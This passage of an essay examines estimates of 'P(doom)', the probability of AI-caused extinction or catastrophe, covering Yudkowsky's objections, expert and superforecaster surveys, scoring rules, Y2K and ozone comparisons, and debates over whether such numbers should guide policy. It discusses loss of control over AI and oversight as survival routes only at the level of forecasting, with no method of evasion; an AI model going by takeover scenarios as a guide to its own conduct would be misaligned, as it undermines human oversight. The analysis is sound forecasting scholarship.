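His first objection is that people should want the probability of doom *conditional on an action*. The pause example supports him, as long as "conditional on" means that someone takes the action, not that we hear about it. His second objection is that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, as Ana and Ben do. One commenter compared such people to two people who have each calculated an average. If both say "seven", they will think they agree, although the numbers they averaged may not overlap at all.

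Yudkowsky also objects that the figures are in fact rough log-odds, and that people may harm their own thinking by forcing their intuitions into such terms. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. Someone whose feeling about AI is "even odds, give or take one step" therefore has a range from 27% to 73%, which a single figure would hide. This is a good reason to give a range, as the post recommends, but a weaker reason to give no numbers. Another commenter pointed out that numbers make beliefs clearer and easier to check for consistency, and had never seen Yudkowsky explain at length why the disadvantages are greater.

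Fourth, he objects that most people lack the elementary training needed to express such a number meaningfully. The NATO officials' overconfidence suggests he is right, though a two-minute explanation improved their scores. Finally, he thinks P(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign" and makes it harder to think calmly about the factual questions that ought to come first. One commenter had noticed people with high figures advising others to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

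Yudkowsky suggests asking instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that someone thinks would prevent extinction. This clearly helps because the answer has to name something people could do. It would immediately distinguish Ana's view from Ben's. One commenter recalled arguing fruitlessly with someone about free speech, then quickly agreeing once they discussed particular rules for social media. The commenter expected the same to happen with AI.

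Other commenters found the question hard to answer. It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, which could be the United Nations, American regulators or the staff of the leading companies. No single policy may be both necessary and sufficient, because several different ones could work, or because several partial measures might be needed together. Policies also reduce risk by degrees. One commenter asked whether a policy that "prevents" extinction has to lower its probability to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France for fifty years, and thought it better to ask which policies would best support peace. (A third complained that this was like objecting to a plan for mending a door because a new hinge only *probably* fixes it.)

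Somebody who believed the figures in the pause example would have to say that pausing is not sufficient, because it still leaves a 40% risk if AI is hard to make safe. That answer omits the fact that a pause lowers the overall risk by more than a third, from 35% to 22.5%. Yudkowsky's question suits people who think that one large measure, such as a worldwide ban, would nearly eliminate the danger and that anything less would achieve little. People who disagree would do better to say which policy they think would reduce the risk most, and by how much.

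One commenter thought it would be "crazy" for people working on AI takeover never to estimate its overall probability. The commenter found it most useful to estimate the risk for each combination of how AI turns out and what people do about it. These are the same quantities as the four risks in the table about pauses. To decide whether to prepare for the hard case or the easy one, a researcher also needs the probability of each case. Anyone who has all these estimates can calculate an overall probability in a few lines.

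### Asking experts about conditions and policies

The Forecasting Research Institute has spent several years asking conditional questions about AI, mostly to learn what would change a forecast rather than what a policy would do. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. They scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much knowing the answer is expected to improve a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

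Questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of AI catastrophe can be hard to find. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who looked for events before 2030 that would most change their views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of that gap.

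A question can also be very informative and still be a poor guide to policy. In the pause example, "Will the leading developers pause?" would score well because the forecast moves from 26.5% to 33% if they pause and to 20% if they don't. But the forecast rises with a pause even though pausing reduces the risk. Questions chosen for their value of information are good for finding warning signs, but policymakers should not read these changes in the forecast as estimates of what their policies would achieve.

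Other studies compare forecasts under different assumptions about what AI can do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, gets its forecasts from four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median estimate in September was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. When each model assumed unusually fast progress over the next six months, the estimate was 1.42 times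 as high, or about 0.67%.

A law that slowed AI down might not cut the risk by the same factor, because unusually fast progress could reflect weak regulation or fierce competition, and these might remain dangerous even if the law held capabilities back. The project has also produced preliminary forecasts for different policies, which are closer to what a government needs.

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on policy because it compared business as usual with practical precautions. For AI systems that pursue unintended goals, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was eight percentage points lower with the precautions, at 9%. For dangerous capabilities, it was ten points lower, at 12%. An official can compare these reductions in risk with the cost of the precautions. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, lowering its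 probability by eight points is worth $8 billion.

The estimates are still rough. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different measures. The largest reductions were mostly in the risks that started highest, perhaps only because those had further to fall. The experts may also have credited the precautions with the effects of other improvements they imagined alongside them, since a world whose governments take sensible measures against AI risk is probably better run in other ways too.

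A survey could reduce this last problem by stating why the policy happens. Researchers could tell half the experts that a court ruling on an unrelated matter will force the leading developers to pause for two years, and the other half that the court has ruled the other way. The experts would then have no reason to treat the pause as evidence that AI was especially dangerous or governments especially wise, so the gap between the two groups' estimates would be closer to the effect of the pause itself.

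*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) suggests asking AI forecasters for conditional forecasts on many combinations of background facts, then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. The formula for P(D | do(pause)) does this with one background fact, the difficulty of making AI safe. Ten yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for a machine. The comparison would still mislead if an important background fact were left out.

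Testing how well AI systems predict a policy's effects is hard because nobody can rerun the same year with a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations, to run such tests. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

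## Can an estimate of P(doom) be checked?

Checking a 70% forecast of rain takes a long record, because one day's weather can't show whether the forecast was right. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 70 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast. Calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

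Scoring rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better, also reward a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day averages 0.21. One who can sort the days into those with a 90% chance of rain and those with a 10% chance averages 0.09.

Both checks need many outcomes, and P(doom) has at most one. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast, so the scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts. If humanity survives, a forecast of *p* gets a Brier score of p², where lower is better and the best possible forecast is zero. Someone who believes the risk is 50% but cares only about the score should therefore announce 0%.

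### What would survival show?

Suppose one person puts the chance of a particular AI catastrophe by a given date at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and the date passes without the catastrophe. That outcome had a 95% chance under the first forecast and a 50% chance under the second, so it favours the first by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 / 0.50). Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the first about a 66% chance of being the right one.

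If they had disagreed in the same way about ten unrelated dangers and none had happened, the ratios would multiply to about 600 to 1. A long record can therefore separate good forecasters from bad ones when a single outcome can't.

How much survival shows depends on which estimates it has to separate:

| Lower estimate | Higher estimate | How far survival favours the lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | 1.03 to 1 |
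| 5% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 10 to 1 |

The top row shows the superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Survival to 2100 would provide almost no evidence about which forecast was better. It would provide substantial evidence for the 50% estimate over the 95% estimate in the bottom row, because survival is ten times as likely under the 50% estimate. It wouldn't settle that disagreement, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), argues that no outcome could. Very high estimates are easier to discredit than low ones, provided they come with a date.

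### Disasters that didn't happen

Even this evidence can vanish if people act on the warning. Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% with a treaty and 40% without one. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 5% either way. If governments sign and no catastrophe follows, Ana gets no credit over the sceptic, because both gave that result a 95% chance. If governments refuse and no catastrophe follows, the result favours the sceptic by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1.

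People still argue about the year 2000 computer bug for this reason. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, and experts warned that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The world spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs. The day passed with only scattered faults.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin says he thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet these countries had little trouble. Many small businesses apparently fixed faults as they appeared. He notes that officials who called for repairs took little risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Neither Australia nor the United States seriously compared the costs with the benefits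 afterwards.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had checked Y2K repairs himself, disagrees. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) lists faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. In one such test, computers at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down the reactor. About a tenth of Visa's card-swiping machines, or 1.3 million, would have failed. Engineers missed some faults, and he counts 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries. He says those who started late had few problems because suppliers had already fixed the most widely used products and latecomers could borrow the tools. Quiggin answers that if fixes spread so easily, Australia could have waited for them too.

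Both sides are probably partly right. The tests show that the faults were real, while Italy's experience suggests that most of the repairs could have waited. Even Thomas thinks people exaggerated the threat. But historians can reach this conclusion only because some countries prepared much less than others, and because engineers could test the date change in advance. An AI catastrophe would affect every country, so none could serve as a comparison the way Italy did, and nobody can test in advance what superintelligence will do.

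Another way to judge an averted disaster is to calculate what would have happened if no one had acted. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world that never regulated ozone-destroying chemicals and made 3% more of them every year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at middle latitudes in the northern summer.

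The simulation strongly supports the scientists who gave the warning, because laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations back up its chemistry. It is still a scenario projection, and people who sunburned twice as fast every summer would probably have acted before 2060, with or without the Montreal Protocol. Even so, it shows the danger they would have faced, and nobody has a comparably well-tested model of what advanced AI would do.

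### Should governments ignore the number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this lack of evidence makes P(doom) unfit to guide public policy. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to check an estimate of P(doom) is to count similar past events. Car insurers do this with the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves some judgement, but think AI catastrophe is far more unusual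 than the wars and revolutions that forecasters normally handle.

A forecaster could also derive the number from a reliable theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No such theory exists for AI. One reader of the essay added that the asteroid figure is simple partly because it assumes nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no equivalent baseline, since AI would not exist without human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell.

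The forecaster's record is the remaining thing to check, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophe, just as we wouldn't believe a good election forecaster who predicted an imminent alien landing. They also think you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that the second says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would come out ahead on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

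Those figures are right for total scores, but looking only at the exaggerator's 1% forecasts would reveal the error much sooner. The events in those forecasts have an average probability of 0.5%, so about 10 in every 2,000 would happen instead of 20. If 1% were correct, there would be only about a 1% chance of 10 or fewer happening. An insurer might have a few thousand forecasts of rare events, but nobody has that many for anything like AI catastrophe, so the problem is still the missing reference class.

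Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on these forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them. They argue that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they could accept, and that an expert's hunch is not enough to justify preventing someone from releasing an AI model. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make the danger worse.

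The demand for reasons is fair, but the claim that restrictions would raise the risk needs the same kind of support. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus also made it in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how much restrictions would raise the risk and over what range of risks the preferred policies would work. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for most laws, but it rules out restrictions when evidence is scarce on both sides.

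### In defence of a number

The blogger Scott Alexander has often defended assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he objects to vague words for much the same reason as Sherman Kent. "Unlikely" can mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency planning a trip to Mars might act differently in each case.

Alexander also denies that giving a probability implies having good evidence for it. He would give 50% to a fair coin landing heads, and also to a coin that he suspects is biased without knowing which way. The probability states only how likely he thinks the outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask. He adds that people who complain that they know nothing about AI's dangers would rarely accept 50%. They have some grounds for an estimate, such as knowing that most technologies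 haven't destroyed the world.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about that. They object that P(doom) estimates in particular are unreliable, and Alexander's best evidence doesn't answer that objection. He describes a team of forecasters who might give a president a 17% chance of impeachment. An oil company using the team's numbers would do better over the years than one using random numbers, he points out, and its profits would show that the team's numbers were good. As Cosmos Institute objects, calibration describes a forecaster's whole record, not any single estimate, and the record comes from questions that are answered early.

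The Metaculus manager's reply makes the more modest claim that the numbers help people find out where they disagree. Suppose you put the risk at one in a million and I put it at 10%. We agree that we would raise our estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. You would go up to one in a thousand, because you had given such an attack a 1% chance, while I would go up only to 10.2%, because I had given it an 80% chance.

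The example also shows that some errors in P(doom) can be found without waiting until 2100. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom, gives a probability of one in 100,000. Your overall estimate can't be lower than that, so one in a million was at least ten times too low given your other estimates. Checking for consistency can show that at least one estimate is wrong, but estimates that pass the check may still be inaccurate.

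### The same ignorance, different numbers

Breaking P(doom) into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the estimate then depends on the choice of steps. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows this with the four survival stories from Cappelen and colleagues (scientific barriers, a ban, harmless goals and oversight). Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance, so the chance that all four fail, P(doom), would be 6.25%.

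Grossi points out that the best tool for overseeing powerful AI may be other AI that already has safe goals, which isn't available if attempts to give AI safe goals have failed. Someone who places half their hope for oversight in that tool should therefore cut the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, which raises P(doom) to about 9.4%. Dividing the hope three ways, with a ban on research as another form of oversight, raises P(doom) to 10.4%.

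There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding "something else saves us" as a fifth story with a 50% chance halves the original figure to about 3.1%. If "something else" turns out to be four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Someone who claims to know nothing can therefore reach any of these answers, the highest of which is about 27 times the lowest.

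Grossi concludes that we probably can't give P(doom) a number or even a range without an assumption about the unknown stories. That is too strong, because most of the variation comes from the rule of giving 50% to whatever is on the list, which has the same defect as giving equal weight to every climate scenario. Someone with opinions about bans and oversight needn't change them just because a category has been split in two. But the example does show that estimates from people who haven't thought much about the steps may mostly reflect how many steps somebody else wrote down.

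Some interactions between survival stories don't fit into a list of steps. Grossi suggests that a ban could fail and leave people worse at controlling AI because it also stopped safety research. Trying one survival story would then make another less likely.

### What do the short-range forecasts show?

People who do well on short-range forecasts may deserve more trust on long-range ones that nobody can grade. The tournament's organisers hoped to test this. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and green technology.

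Overall, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. (A rule that always predicts no change will also have a perfect record on human extinction, up to the day it fails.)

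Results on AI were less even. Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further out. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
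| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. That is stronger evidence about who understood the pace of AI than survival to 2100 would be about whether 5% or 50% was the better P(doom). The four results aren't independent, though, because they all depend on the same advances in language models.

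The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but their higher estimates of extinction may not be more accurate. On questions about green technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own subject to advance quickly, and AI happened to be one that did. Fast progress also doesn't have to mean danger, since someone could have predicted every score in the table and still think AI will be easy to control.

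The institute checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. So the short-range record doesn't yet favour either the worried or the unworried. More questions can be scored in 2030, which will allow a test of forecasts made about eight years ahead.

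People can get better at forecasting AI if they see their results soon enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. At first, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. The review recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away.

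AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Revenue was about twice what participants had expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The error about public concern is only one result, but it matters more for P(doom) than the other two, because someone's estimate may be low on the assumption that an alarmed public will demand action, and these forecasters expected more alarm than there was.

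### What does the number measure?

One possible check is whether people would bet at the odds their P(doom) implies, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A loan partly avoids this problem. A sceptic could lend £100 now, to be repaid with extra at the deadline if the world is still there. Ignoring ordinary interest, a borrower who puts doom at 50% breaks even by promising £200, while a lender who puts it at 5% needs only about £105, so both should be happy with £150. But the terms people accept would also depend on whether the lender trusts the borrower to pay and how much the borrower wants money now. Few people who state a P(doom) have put it to any such test.

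Alexander treats the number as a pointer to arguments. He compares hearing that Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% to hearing that climatologists believe in global warming, which is a reason to think that arguments exist and to read them. Careful people do use the number this way, and Carlsmith's six premises are an example of an estimate given with its reasoning. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement that climatologists have. When equally well-informed people give estimates as far apart as 1% and 90%, a listener has to read the arguments anyway.

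An overall P(doom) also includes a prediction of what people will do, which is the easiest part to check. In a few years, for example, we will know the answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about governments restricting AI releases. Someone who is repeatedly wrong about what governments and companies do should lose some credibility on P(doom), even if nobody can check their views about the technology.

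Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the numbers mainly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". There is some evidence for this in AI Impacts' survey, where naming a mechanism for the disaster doubled the median answer, as would be expected if people were reporting a feeling. But a higher number doesn't always mean more concern. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, though many people with a much lower figure are more frightened.

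A probability given in a tournament can also be a prediction of other people's forecasts. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, the persuasion tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. Researchers have found that this works well for some questions with known answers, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. For AI catastrophe, it could reward people for guessing what others will say rather than for estimating the risk, particularly now that the first tournament's medians are public and everyone can start from them. The two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse. After readers complained, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its post *Introducing LEAP*, which had reported answers to a question about other people's judgements as though they were ordinary probabilities.

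One person's P(doom) can combine all these meanings, in proportions that the person may not know. One way to learn more is to check whether the estimate later changes as the person predicted. Suppose someone's P(doom) is 20%, and they think there is an even chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 that would raise it to 30%. To be consistent, they must expect to lower it to 10% if no such accident happens, because 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Researchers could record both figures now and ask again in 2030. If the number summarises arguments, the person should change it roughly as predicted, unless other news has intervened. If it expresses a mood, they will probably raise it after an accident but find reasons not to lower it if none happens.
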